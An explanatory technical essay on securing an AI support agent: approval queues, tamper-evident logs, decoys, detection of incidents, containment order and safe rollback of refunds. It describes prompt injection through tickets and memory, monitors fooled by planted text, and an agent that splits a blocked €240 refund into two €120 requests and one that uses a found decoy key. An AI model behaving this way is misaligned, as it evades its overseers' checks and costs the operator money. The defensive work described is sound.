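A better summary would help only up to a point. The models that wrote the summaries usually labelled planted instructions as suspicious, but rarely did so for planted data that looked like an ordinary record. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that has only the text and no separate evidence of who wrote it:

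p(real) − p(forged) ≤ D

Here p(real) is the probability that the system accepts a value from a genuine record, and p(forged) is the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. D measures the statistical difference between the texts of genuine and forged records, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). If forged records look exactly like genuine ones, D is 0, and the system must accept values from both equally often.

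One solution gives the agent the summary but gives the policy generator only the user's original messages. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives. Before generating a policy, the software checks that every message is present, unaltered and in order. If any check fails, it installs an empty policy that permits nothing. No attack succeeded in 40 test runs where the agent used the summary. The agent completed 19 of the 40 tasks with the summary as a tool result, compared with 27 without compaction, so compaction still lost useful information.

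The researchers increased the risk by having Progent's software write a new policy for each request, although it normally writes its initial policy once per session. They had a good reason, because with a single fixed policy the agent completed the user's second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 with new policies.

Compaction cannot alter the support agent's refund policy, because the policy takes its facts from the login and the order database, but it could distort an approval that exists only in the conversation. Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user who reported that a summary had recorded the assistant's own plan as the user's authorisation. If an employee approves a €240 refund, the policy engine should therefore store that approval in its own database.

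### Approval by a person

Risk is the usual reason to hold a call for human review, but Xiang and colleagues argue that ambiguity is the more fundamental one. A user who asks for "urgent" emails has their own idea of what counts as urgent, so even a perfect model may need clarification. The shop's rules may not settle whether a loyal customer should get a refund two days after the deadline. The engine could hold such cases even when the amount is small.

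The employee needs enough information to make an independent decision. The policy engine should therefore build the request from the facts it has looked up, not from the model's summary, and mark anything the customer wrote as a claim:

```
REFUND €240: oak table, order 5512
Paid:              €240, three weeks ago
Customer's login:  matches the order
Earlier refunds:   none on this order, two on this account
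Held because:      amount is above €200
Customer's claim:  "a leg snapped off" (no photo)
```

The approval should apply only to this order and amount, work once and expire soon. When the employee approves the refund, the engine should look up the facts again and recheck the rules that lead to denial, because the shop may have refunded the table in the meantime. If nobody answers before the request expires, the refund does not go ahead.

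An employee can review only so many requests a day. Suppose the agent handles 300 tickets a day with four tool calls each, and a careful decision takes three minutes. Approving every call would take 60 hours of work a day. If 40 of the tickets lead to refunds averaging €45, the engine could allow about 11 before reaching the €500 daily limit. An employee would need nearly an hour and a half to review the other 29. The shop could shorten the queue by raising the limit, but an attacker could then take more money before an employee reviewed any refunds.

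Employees can become careless about approvals even when the queue is manageable. If one held refund in a hundred is fraudulent, an employee who approves everything will be right 99% of the time and may not learn about the mistakes for weeks. An attacker could also submit many harmless claims to make approval feel routine before sending a fraudulent one.

The Progent experiments give some idea of how much careless approval might weaken security. In the main tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for new permissions, to imitate a user with little security awareness, and attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every such request, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, which suggests that a good policy engine can keep the number of requests low.

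Careless approval did little harm in that test because the initial rules had already blocked most of the attacks. Those attacks were set in advance, whereas an attacker who knows that the user approves everything would target the approval step. The careful reviewer also had an easier job than a shop employee who has to handle 29 refunds a day. Wang and colleagues inspected the code that AgentSpec's rules had flagged and allowed 58 of the 333 attempts as harmless, but they were researchers examining deliberately risky cases. Neither experiment measured how closely people check requests after months of approving mostly honest ones.

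The shop could measure this by occasionally adding fake claims that employees should reject, with payment disabled. If employees approve many of these, the shop should send them fewer requests or stop counting their approval as a strong safeguard.

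## Detecting an incident and stopping the agent

Some harmful actions will get past the policy engine because its rules allow them or an employee approves them without looking closely. The shop then has to notice the problem, trace it to an agent and a credential, and stop the agent before it does much more harm. All of this depends on records the shop was already keeping. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2025) draws on his work leading the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers through security incidents. He finds that customers often lack records of what their AI systems read and did, and nobody can create those records afterwards.

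### What the log has to contain

Suppose the shop's accounts show two refunds of €120 on one €240 table. To find out why, an investigator needs five kinds of record:

| Record | In this case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The ticket, the standing instructions and any notes from memory | What text the model was working from |
| Tool calls and results | Each refund request, the policy engine's decision and the payment service's reply | What the agent requested and what happened |
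| Authority | The token, the customer it acted for and any employee's approval | Whose permission the agent used |
| Configuration | The versions of the model, harness, tools and refund policy | Which software and rules were in force |
| Downstream effects | Payments, emails and changes by programs that reacted to the refunds | What the shop may have to repair |

The table summarizes six kinds of evidence that SC Media, a trade publication for security professionals, recommends collecting. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adds that operators should keep the model's raw output, because running the same prompt again may produce something different.

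The log should include failed requests. Perhaps the agent first asked to refund the full €240, and the policy engine held the request for an employee. The agent then made two requests for €120, each below the €200 limit. A log of successful payments would show only two ordinary refunds. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which a policy check blocks an agent's email and the agent tries again with altered text. Without a record of the blocked attempt, an auditor can't tell a run that followed the policy from one that worked around it.

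Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant log entries, no one can tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule, however many entries there are. For instance, if the shop doesn't log approvals, it can't use the log to check whether anyone approved a €240 refund.

The harness can also change the information available to the agent without a tool call, for example when it replaces a long conversation with a summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore proposes recording each summary, each merge of notes into long-term memory and each return to an earlier state. It also warns that these records contain users' data, so operators need rules on who may read them and how long to keep them. A log of everything the support agent reads will soon contain customers' addresses, so the shop has to protect it as carefully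 as the order database.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent with write access to its log could erase evidence of an incident, deliberately or while clearing disk space, so the harness and policy engine should send each entry to a separate system for which the agent has no credentials.

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. The next is an append-only log, which prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. The third level links the entries with hashes, which are short fingerprints of data:

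hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash and H is the hash function. Changing an entry changes its hash, which no longer matches the next link in the chain. However, someone who can replace the whole log can recalculate every hash. The highest level adds digital signatures, which outsiders can verify and which an intruder would need the signing key to forge.

This protection need not slow the agent much. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a system that checks tool calls before they run and writes a signed, hash-linked record of each, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

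A signature shows that nobody has altered an entry since the software signed it, but the entry may have been wrong from the start. The shop should compare the agent's log with logs kept by the systems that receive its requests. On ticket 812, when the payment service's confirmation got lost, the harness recorded one refund and the bank recorded two. A nightly comparison would reveal the difference, even if an attacker had taken over the harness.

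An agent's explanation is weaker evidence than its tool log. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) points out that the log can establish what the agent submitted and what came back, whereas the explanation records only what the agent said. If the support agent writes "the customer confirmed that no refund arrived", the investigator has to check that claim against the ticket, because the model may have made it up or repeated a planted sentence. SC Media likewise treats a model's reasoning summaries as a useful supplement that may not match how the model reached its decision.

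Investigators can recover only part of what a missing log would have contained. Nian and colleagues describe a method that places a statistical pattern in each agent's text as the agent writes, so that an auditor can later identify which agent wrote it. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers from the output, the method correctly attributed only 21.5–24.5% of it, compared with 0–4.2% for the alternatives. The operator has to install the method in advance, and it can't show whether an action complied with policy.

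### Unusual behaviour and decoys

Logs don't reveal an incident unless someone checks them. CoSAI recounts the 2019 breach of Capital One, a US bank, in which an intruder took the personal data of over 106 million people. The bank had logs of the activity, but it learned of the breach from an outsider.

One way to check logs automatically is to compare an agent's behaviour with a baseline of what is normal for it. SC Media suggests raising an alarm when an agent does any of the following:

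- uses a credential from an unexpected machine or program;
- calls a tool that its task doesn't need;
- produces more output than its historical average plus three standard deviations;
- makes more calls to other services than its delegated authority allows.

Suppose an agent normally looks up 300 orders a day, with a standard deviation of 20. A similar volume rule would raise an alarm above 360. An attacker who copied 50 extra orders a day would usually go undetected, and a legitimate rush before Christmas might trigger the alarm. SC Media acknowledges this trade-off. It also advises operators to send agents' records to the security tools their staff already use, because nobody will watch a separate screen.

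A decoy is a fake record, credential or tool that no legitimate task needs. The shop could add an invented customer to its order database, with an email address the shop controls. No real ticket involves this customer, so a lookup should raise an alarm, and an email to the address would suggest that someone had copied the customer list. The shop would have to exempt its backup program from the alarm, because that program reads every record.

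Decoys can also be placed inside the agent system. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes fake tools with names such as "admin_shell", which a support agent has no reason to call. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) places fake credentials in the model's prompt, while the software that runs the tools gets the real ones from a separate store. A fake credential in the agent's reply shows that the model has leaked part of its prompt. This method doesn't cover credentials sent as tool-call arguments, which is a serious gap for an agent that acts mainly through tools.

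Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested whether attacking agents actually use decoys. The agent's goal was to export protected records from a mock service, where a debugging page leaked a real key. In the first runs, the decoys were elsewhere on the service. The agent ignored them, took the real key and exported the records in six requests. Ghifiardi then changed the debugging page itself and ran 20 sessions with each version:

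| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent exported records | Sessions in which it lost access |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leaks a real key | 20 | 0 |
| Removed | 0 | 0 |
| Returns a decoy key | 0 | 19 |

The prevention came entirely from removing the real key, while the decoy provided a way to identify and cut off the attacker. The models were small (4 and 9.7 billion parameters), and in the 60 sessions the task told the agent which pages to try. Larger models might avoid the decoy or find other weaknesses.

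One legitimate agent also used the decoy. It had the correct key in its prompt, but it fetched the debugging page, tried the key it found there and lost its access. Ghifiardi counts this as a false positive, since no attacker was involved. But an agent that uses a key it finds instead of its own is misbehaving, and its operator would probably want to know. Ghifiardi recommends a response that is easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute loss of access in these tests.

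### A hundred false alarms for two real ones

Decoys raise few alarms, but a detector that scores every tool call can raise far too many. Suppose a large retailer's agents make 100,000 calls a day, of which 2 are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it produces:

- Real alarms: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9
- False alarms: 99,998 × 0.001 ≈ 100

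Only about one in 54 of the alarms is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, employees will spend 17 hours a day on them.

The false alarms dominate because harmful calls are so rare. If p is the share of calls that are harmful, s the share of harmful calls the detector catches, and f the share of harmless calls it wrongly flags, then:

share of alarms that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

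Catching every harmful call would raise the number of real alarms only from 1.9 to 2. To make half of all alarms real, the retailer would have to reduce f to about 0.0019%, or one false alarm per 53,000 harmless calls.

Available tests are too small to establish rates like that. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, which would mean about 1,200 false alarms a day for the retailer. Aegis blocks flagged calls or holds them for a person, so each false alarm would also interrupt legitimate work. Even a detector that made no mistakes on 500 harmless calls could plausibly have a false-alarm rate as high as 0.6%.

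The retailer can reduce the workload by alerting employees only to calls that could do serious harm. If 5,000 of the daily calls move money, send messages or change records, the same detector would raise about 5 false alarms a day. The retailer would still log the other 95,000 calls, but would respond more slowly to harm that began with a call that only read data.

A second check can also reduce false alarms, but it may dismiss some real ones. If it dismissed 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones, the retailer would have 10 false alarms a day instead of 100, but would catch 85.5% of harmful calls instead of 95%. The second check will dismiss fewer false alarms if it uses a similar model to read the same text.

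The shop's support agent makes about 1,200 calls a day, so this detector would raise roughly one false alarm daily, which an employee can handle. But if harmful calls are as rare as at the retailer, a real alarm will come only about once every six weeks, after some 50 false ones, and by then the employee may no longer be checking them carefully.

### When the monitor fails

A crashed monitor raises no alarms, so a crash looks the same as a day without incidents. The shop can guard against this by having the monitor send the policy engine a signal every minute. It should also regularly run a test event that should trigger an alarm, because a monitor may keep sending signals after it stops receiving the agent's logs.

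If either check fails, the policy engine should hold refunds and outgoing emails until someone repairs the monitor. The agent could still read tickets and draft replies. As with a failed database lookup, some honest customers would wait longer for their refunds. A two-minute grace period would avoid interruptions from brief network faults, but an agent making two calls a second could make 240 in that time.

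A monitor can also fail while it is running. If a monitor uses a language model to read the agent's logs, text planted in a ticket may deceive it as well as the agent. CoSAI recommends strong security controls for such monitors. A simple rule that checks the total refunded would still raise an alarm even if both models were fooled.

### How much an agent can do before it stops

Suppose an agent calls the order service twice a second and has just received a token that lasts an hour. An employee spots a problem and revokes the token at the authorization service. If the order service checks only the token's signature and expiry time, it will keep accepting the revoked token, and the agent can make 7,200 more calls (2 × 3,600) before the token expires.

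The total delay also includes the time before the employee acts. Let r be the highest rate at which the agent can make calls. After its first harmful call, it can continue while the shop detects the problem, decides what to do and makes the credentials stop working. The number of further calls, N, is therefore limited by:

N ≤ r × (T_detect + T_decide + T_revoke)

At two calls a second, the limits look like this:

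| Arrangement | Detect | Decide | Revoke | Most further calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One-hour tokens | 5 min | 10 min | 60 min | 9,000 |
| Ten-minute tokens | 5 min | 10 min | 10 min | 3,000 |
| Services check every token for revocation | 5 min | 10 min | About 0 | 1,800 |
| Software also pauses the agent without waiting for a person | 5 min | About 0 | About 0 | 600 |

Limiting the agent to one call every ten seconds would divide all these figures by 20. The rate has to include calls made by the agent's sub-agents, and revocation has to cover every credential they hold. The bound excludes work the agent has already passed to other programs, such as refunds waiting in the nightly payment file.

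The bound is a number of calls, so it doesn't measure damage. A single email can disclose the whole customer list, while thousands of refund requests may cost no more than the €500 daily limit.

A gateway that handles every request can revoke an agent's access very quickly. In a cloud test by Ghifiardi, an attacker logged in to a decoy, and the gateway refused its next export request within 303 milliseconds, although its token was still valid. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. In a separate test with several agents, three lost access between 39 and 59 seconds after the service offered them the decoy key. The gateway revoked each agent's access as soon as the agent used the key, so nearly all of the delay was in detection. These were single runs in a small lab. If an agent calls several outside companies directly, its operator may have to wait for each company to stop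 accepting the agent's credentials.

### The order of containment

When the support agent may be compromised, responders can contain it in six steps:

1. **Pause new actions.** The policy engine refuses all the agent's tool calls, and the harness stops giving it tickets.
2. **Revoke credentials.** Responders revoke the agent's tokens and the identity document it uses to obtain new ones. Otherwise the agent can simply request another token.
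3. **Cut network access.** The gateway blocks the agent's machines, in case their code has a route around the policy engine.
4. **Stop sub-agents and scheduled jobs.** They may have their own credentials, and a job set for midnight could start the agent again.
5. **Freeze shared storage.** Memory and shared files become read-only, and other programs stop acting on them. This keeps planted notes from reaching other agents and stops the accounting program from paying false refunds.
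6. **Preserve evidence.** Responders copy the paused machines, the agent's memory and the logs before anyone restarts or deletes anything.

Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a blog post by a cyber-risk company, gives a similar but shorter list. It claims that these steps take minutes and that working out what happened takes longer.

SC Media warns that responders may also stop the wrong agent if they don't trace a credential back through each delegation to the person who first authorized the work. It suggests testing in advance whether staff can trace any active credential this way within two minutes.

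CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment. This makes sense for containment steps that destroy evidence, such as resetting the agent's memory. But if copying a disk takes half an hour, an agent making two calls a second could make 3,600 more in the meantime. Pausing the agent first avoids most of this conflict because it leaves the machine's contents in place. Responders also have to turn off automatic clean-up, since a single-use machine would otherwise discard its contents when the job ends.

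The controls for these steps should not depend on the system that is failing. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) recommends an isolated control interface with higher privileges than the AI system. With such an interface, the shop's employees can pause the agent from a separate login, even if its harness has crashed or an attacker has taken it over.

### When stopping leaves work half done

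Stopping an agent between two related actions can leave a task half done. Suppose the shop now lets the support agent exchange damaged goods. The agent has cancelled a customer's order for a broken lamp but not yet created the replacement. If the shop stops it there, the customer gets neither a refund nor a new lamp. Saul warns that killing an agent can corrupt the systems that depend on it, and that improvised containment sometimes does more damage than the attacker.

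Responders can add a step between pausing the agent and revoking its credentials. In this step, the policy engine refuses new tasks while a separate program finishes or cancels any unfinished exchange within a fixed time, perhaps 30 seconds. This program should use its own credentials and the shop's records, because the agent may still be following an attacker's instructions. Without such a program, responders can stop the agent and give an employee a list of unfinished exchanges.

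If the agent is sending data out, they should change the sequence again and cut its network access first. This leaves the exchange half-finished, but repairing an order is better than leaking a customer list that the shop can't recall.

These choices are hard to make during an incident. Saul recommends preparing a decision tree for each part of an AI system that lists the ways to contain it, what each would cost the business and who may accept that cost. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, says that finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, so it calls for a short-term containment plan before any AI system goes into use. The support agent's plan could include a way for employees to answer tickets without the agent.

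### Stopping all or part of the agent

The shop doesn't always have to stop the whole agent. Suppose an employee needs ten minutes to handle a ticket alone, or two minutes to check and send a draft that the agent has written. With 300 tickets a day, the options compare as follows:

| Option | What stops | What continues | Employee time |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Full shutdown | All of the agent's work | Nothing | 50 hours a day |
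| Removal of write access | Refunds, emails and changes to records or memory | Reading tickets and drafting replies | 10 hours a day |
| Isolation of one session | The run that is handling one ticket | All other tickets | 10 minutes |

CoSAI's framework contains close equivalents of all three: taking an agent offline, disabling its tools and quarantining a session. In its sample playbook for prompt injection, the response depends on how the injection arrived. If it came in a user's message, the operator suspends that session and has a person review its prompts. If it came from a web page, the operator filters or removes the page's text. If someone planted it in the agent's configuration, the operator takes the agent offline, because the configuration affects every session. The playbook is a template that an operator would still have to test.

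By this reasoning, the shop could respond to the planted "audit" request by isolating one session, provided the agent hadn't saved any of the text in memory. CoSAI's playbook for poisoned memory includes both isolating the session and blocking access to the affected part of the memory. If the agent is paying refunds twice because confirmations keep getting lost, the fault could affect any ticket, so isolating one session won't help. The shop should instead remove the agent's ability to issue refunds.

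When responders remove an agent's write access, they must also block every way it can send data out, including email and web requests. An agent that can't change an order database but can still send email could disclose every order it can read. If responders suspect that an attacker has found another way to send data, they may need to remove read access too.

Isolating one session causes little disruption, but the shop can rely on it only if its logs show how far the problem has spread. The Japan AI Safety Institute argues that organisations that can't see the cause of a failure tend to shut down more than they need to. Good logs therefore reduce the disruption from an incident as well as helping the shop investigate it.

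The retailer with a hundred false alarms a day also needs to match its response to its confidence in an alarm. It could automatically isolate the session behind each alarm, which would take about 17 hours of employees' time, but it couldn't shut down all its agents a hundred times a day. A person should normally decide whether to order a full shutdown, unless the evidence is very strong or the possible harm is severe.

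In CoSAI's example of assigned roles, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, and an engineer carries out the decision after consulting legal staff. Consulting first may be reasonable for a long shutdown, but an agent making two calls a second can make up to 120 more during each minute of consultation. The shop should let whichever employee is on duty pause the agent immediately, and let the incident commander decide how long it stays off.

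## Undoing what the agent did

After employees stop the support agent, they still have to repair what it did. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed something an agent did and 42% had lost revenue to agent failures. A company that sells agent software commissioned the survey, so the respondents may not be typical.

### Three kinds of rollback

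Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, survey research on agents that keep information from one task to the next. They separate three kinds of rollback:

- **Internal-state rollback** returns the agent's own data, such as a stored fact, to an earlier version.
- **Workflow rollback** repairs a task that stopped partway, such as an exchange in which the agent cancelled an order but never created the replacement.
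- **External-effect rollback** deals with something that has already happened outside the agent's system, such as a payment.

Rollback was the rarest capability in the survey. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, 127 with updating it and 66 with forgetting it, but only 27 offered any kind of rollback, all from 2025 or later. The count covers research publications, so it is weak evidence of how many commercial products can undo an action. It also combines all three kinds of rollback, and the researchers say that rollback of external effects is even rarer. They found no work that reported how often recovery succeeds after stored data has been corrupted, or what resources it takes.

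### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if the shop can put the earlier state back by itself. It is compensable if the shop can offset it with a new action, and irreversible if nothing the shop does can take it back. For a support agent that can also exchange damaged goods, the classification might look like this:

| Action | Class | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Archive a ticket | Reversible | Return it to the inbox |
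| Change the delivery address on an order | Reversible until dispatch | Restore the earlier address |
| Create a replacement order | Reversible until dispatch, then compensable | Cancel it, or ask for the goods back |
| Refund €60 | Compensable, if the customer cooperates | Ask for the money back |
| Email a customer | Irreversible | Send a correction |
| Email customers' addresses to a stranger | Irreversible | Warn the customers |

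An agent's mistake can become harder to undo within hours. If the agent enters a wrong address at nine and the parcel leaves at eleven, correcting the record at noon does not bring the parcel back. Detecting mistakes quickly therefore lets operators repair more of the damage.

Refunds are a borderline case. An honest customer will probably return a second €60 refund, but a fraudster won't, so the shop should plan for large refunds as if they were irreversible. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats a refundable purchase as reversible at a cost, but a money transfer as irreversible.

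### What a checkpoint restores

A checkpoint is a saved copy of state to which a system can return. Wu and colleagues examined 12 agent systems and found that their checkpoints cover three different things:

| What the checkpoint mainly covers | Examples | What it generally leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's record of the task, such as messages, results and pending steps | LangGraph, CrewAI | Project files and running programs |
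| The files in a project folder | Hermes, Cline | Running programs and files elsewhere |
| A whole sandbox, including files, memory and running programs | E2B | Everything outside the sandbox |

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a narrower kind of checkpoint. Before the agent overwrites or deletes a file, or changes a configuration, trusted software outside the agent's process saves a copy. It links the copy to the action, the time and the decision that allowed the action. A user can restore that file without changing anything else, and the agent cannot alter the copies.

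Fokou claims that this leaves no truly irreversible action within the system's own domain, but that is true only while the copy exists. By default, his software keeps 100 copies for up to 30 days. If the support agent changed one file for each of its 300 daily tickets, 100 copies would cover only a third of a day's work, and an employee who found the damage the next morning might be too late to undo it. The shop would have to raise the limit enough to keep copies for as long as it takes to detect an incident.

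Fokou recommends that a person approve actions outside the system, such as sending email, before the agent takes them, because restoring a saved copy cannot reverse them. His evaluation used 280 adversarial test cases and measured how many the system blocked (98.9% with default settings), how often it wrongly blocked harmless actions, and the delay it added. He did not test restoration, so the only evidence for the rollback part of the design is that the mechanism is simple and familiar.

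### A refund paid twice

Restoring a checkpoint can itself cause harm. Suppose a €180 bookcase arrives scratched, and the shop owes the customer €40.

| Time | What happens | The agent's record | Total the shop has paid |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 10:00 | The harness saves a checkpoint | Refund due | €0 |
| 10:02 | The agent requests the refund, and the payment service pays it | Refund requested | €40 |
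| 10:03 | The harness crashes before it saves the result | Lost | €40 |
| 10:05 | The harness restores the 10:00 checkpoint | Refund due | €40 |
| 10:06 | The agent requests the refund again | Refund requested | €80 |

The agent behaves correctly at every step, given what its record contains. The shop's refund policy doesn't prevent the second payment, because €80 is less than the price of the bookcase and each request is below the €200 limit. A program can return to an earlier state, but it can't take back what it has already sent to the outside world. Computer scientists call this the output commit problem.

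The harness could save its progress before the payment instead of afterwards. But if it crashes between saving "refund paid" and sending the request, the customer never gets the money. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, with a failure placed between the two steps:

| Order | Workflows that repeated or skipped the action |
|---|---:|
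| Act, then save | 90 of 96 |
| Save, then act | 93 of 96 |

These rates show that changing the order doesn't solve the problem. The researchers deliberately caused the failure at the worst moment, so the rates aren't estimates of how often agents fail in practice.

### A key and a log that survive the restore

Many payment services accept an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result instead of paying again. This works well for an ordinary program that resends exactly the same request. A language model writes the request afresh:

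```
10:02  refund(order 4471, €40, "scratched bookcase",    key a81f)
10:06  refund(order 4471, €40, "scratch on side panel", key c290)
```

If an agent repeats a request with different wording or keys, a duplicate check that compares them won't match the two requests and will allow both. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that a model may produce different text even with its randomness setting at zero, because of small rounding differences in the hardware.

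They tested this with a coding agent and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. The agent made a duplicate transaction in all 10 trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the 10 trials without a restore. The test used one agent and one model, but Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated tool calls or related problems in 12 agent frameworks, including duplicate emails from CrewAI and duplicate charges in n8n, a workflow automation tool. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

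The shop should therefore have the policy engine create the key from its own records, for example "order 4471, claim 1". Both requests then carry the same key, whatever the model writes. The key has to identify the claim as well as the order, because a second item in the same order might also arrive damaged. It should leave out the amount, so that a second attempt with a different amount, such as €45, doesn't get a new key and cause a second payment. If a known key arrives with a different amount, the engine should hold the request for an employee.

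The shop also needs a log that the restore does not affect:

1. Before sending a request, the policy engine writes the key, amount and recipient to the log and marks the entry "pending".
2. It sends the request with the key.
3. When the payment service confirms the payment, the engine saves the confirmation and marks the entry "paid".
4. After a restore, the engine reads the log before it lets the agent act. For a "paid" entry, it gives the agent the saved confirmation. For a "pending" entry, it asks the payment service what happened to that key.

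In the bookcase example, the log still shows "pending" at 10:05. The payment service confirms that it paid €40 at 10:02, and the agent can move on to the customer's email.

If a service can't look up a key, an employee has to settle pending entries by hand. Email is a common example, since a mail server will normally deliver the same message twice. The shop may accept a few duplicate apology emails, but should not accept this risk for payments.

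### Replaying a result or starting a new branch

A second request after a restore is sometimes intentional. Suppose an employee deliberately rewinds the agent because it agreed to refund €40 when the shop owed only €25. The agent should now do something different, but rewinding it does not return the €40 that has already left the shop's account.

Zheng and colleagues propose a tool proxy, ACRFence, that records every irreversible call and compares later calls with that record. After a restore, it responds in one of three ways:

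- If the new call means the same as the old one, the proxy returns the recorded result without sending anything. This is a replay.
- If the new call differs in substance, for instance in its recipient, the proxy blocks it and shows the earlier record. The agent can continue only by explicitly starting a new branch, which the researchers call a fork.
- If the call would reuse a permission that the agent has already spent, the proxy warns the agent before it tries.

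In the example, a new branch should start from the fact that the customer has received €40. The shop can then ask for €15 back or let the customer keep it. If the branch started from the old checkpoint alone, the agent would pay another €25.

Used approvals need separate treatment because restoring an agent can make them usable again. If an employee approves one large refund and the agent uses that approval, restoring an earlier checkpoint makes the approval look unused. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a service that checked only an approval token's signature accepted the used token both times, while a service that kept its own list of used tokens rejected every attempt. The policy engine's database of approvals should therefore also record which ones the agent has used, and the shop should never roll that database back with the agent. HashiCorp Vault, a widely used store for passwords and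 keys, had a similar fault in which a single-use token reappeared after staff restored a snapshot.

ACRFence would use a language model to judge whether two calls mean the same thing, so developers would not have to describe every tool in advance. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the model could make mistakes or that an attacker could manipulate it. They have demonstrated the problem but have not built or tested their solution. The support agent has so few tools that the shop can compare the order, claim, amount and recipient with ordinary code.

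### Other faults after a restore

The double refund is one of five ways in which Wu and colleagues found that a correct restore can produce an incorrect system. They ran 347 tasks on each of five agent systems, restored a randomly chosen checkpoint in each run, and re-executed the relevant later steps. The table gives each fault's share of the 1,735 runs, with examples from the shop:

| Fault | Example | Runs |
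|---|---|---:|
| The checkpoint leaves out something that later steps need | The agent's record says a refund spreadsheet passed its checks, but the harness rebuilds the spreadsheet from a blank template | 67.2% |
| Saved parts come from different times | The conversation says the agent corrected a spreadsheet, but the restored file is the uncorrected one | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed since the checkpoint | An employee has settled the claim in the meantime | 11.4% |
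| The model takes a different path the second time | The agent arranges an exchange instead of a refund, and relies on approval for the refund | 67.7% |
| The agent loses its record of an external effect | The agent pays the €40 again | 2.3% |

A run could have several faults, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The shares measure hazards more than actual damage, because the researchers counted any mismatch or changed result that could make the task fail or alter its outcome. The 2.3% would probably be much higher for the support agent, because it ends nearly every ticket with an email or a payment, while most of the test tasks involved local files, databases or simulated environments.

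E2B saves the whole sandbox and showed neither of the first two faults, so saving more state helps. It still had the other three, because its snapshots can't include the outside world or determine what the model will do next.

Before the agent continues, the shop's software should look up the order and claim again, repeat any check on a restored file, and ask for new approval if the agent's plan has changed. The harness should also save exact values, such as dates instead of relative times. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 references in the agents' state that depended on circumstances outside the checkpoint, most often the word "now". If a checkpoint records that a customer's return period "ends a week from now", restoring it three days later extends the period by three days.

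### Sagas and compensation

Databases can group several changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. Exchanging a broken lamp can't be one database transaction, because the warehouse, payment service and courier each keep their own records. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed sagas for long-running transactions. A saga is a sequence of steps, each with a compensation, which is an action that offsets it.

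| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Reserve a new lamp | C₁: release the lamp |
| T₂ | Charge €10 for a dearer model | C₂: refund €10 |
| T₃ | Book a courier | C₃: cancel the booking |
| T₄ | Email the customer | None |

If a step fails, the software compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. If no courier is available, the exchange runs like this:

T₁, T₂, T₃ fails, C₂, C₁

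The customer gets €10 back, and the lamp returns to stock. But compensation doesn't erase what happened. The customer's bank statement shows two payments, and another customer may have found the lamp out of stock in the meantime. The email comes last because it has no compensation. If the agent had sent it first, the customer would have received a promise the shop couldn't keep.

Compensations can fail too. The €10 refund needs its own key so that the software doesn't pay it twice if it crashes during the repair. If the payment service keeps rejecting the refund, the software should pass the case to an employee with a list of the steps it hasn't yet compensated for.

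With agents, someone also has to decide what the compensations are. SagaLLM, an earlier system that applies sagas to agents, prompts a model to find the compensation for each tool. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises this because the model may invent a wrong answer. For a few tools, employees can write the compensations in advance, and the software can fill in the amounts and order numbers from the log.

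### Holding actions until the task succeeds

A saga lets each step take effect and compensates for it later if necessary. If an action can't be compensated for, the software can hold it until the rest of the task has succeeded. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a transaction for agents as a bounded sequence of model decisions, tool calls and results. The transaction commits only if it meets the task's conditions and violates no invariants. Otherwise the system rolls back its effects or compensates for them.

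Atomix, the system that Mohammadi and colleagues built, treats actions differently depending on their class:

- It carries out reversible actions immediately, and compensates for them if the task fails.
- It postpones actions such as local file changes that it can safely apply later.
- It holds irreversible actions, such as emails, and tells the agent that they are in a queue.

When all the tool calls have finished, the software coordinating the agents closes the transaction to further actions. Atomix then waits for earlier work on the same records to finish before releasing the queue. The wait matters when several agents work at once, for example if one cancels an order while another changes its address. In a simulation of four agents working on the same order, an unprotected system committed about five conflicting changes per run, and Atomix committed none.

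Mohammadi and colleagues also tested how many emails escaped from tasks that the system later abandoned. They tried 500 such emails with each method:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---:|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and retry | 200 |
| Atomix, with email in the wrong class | 300 |
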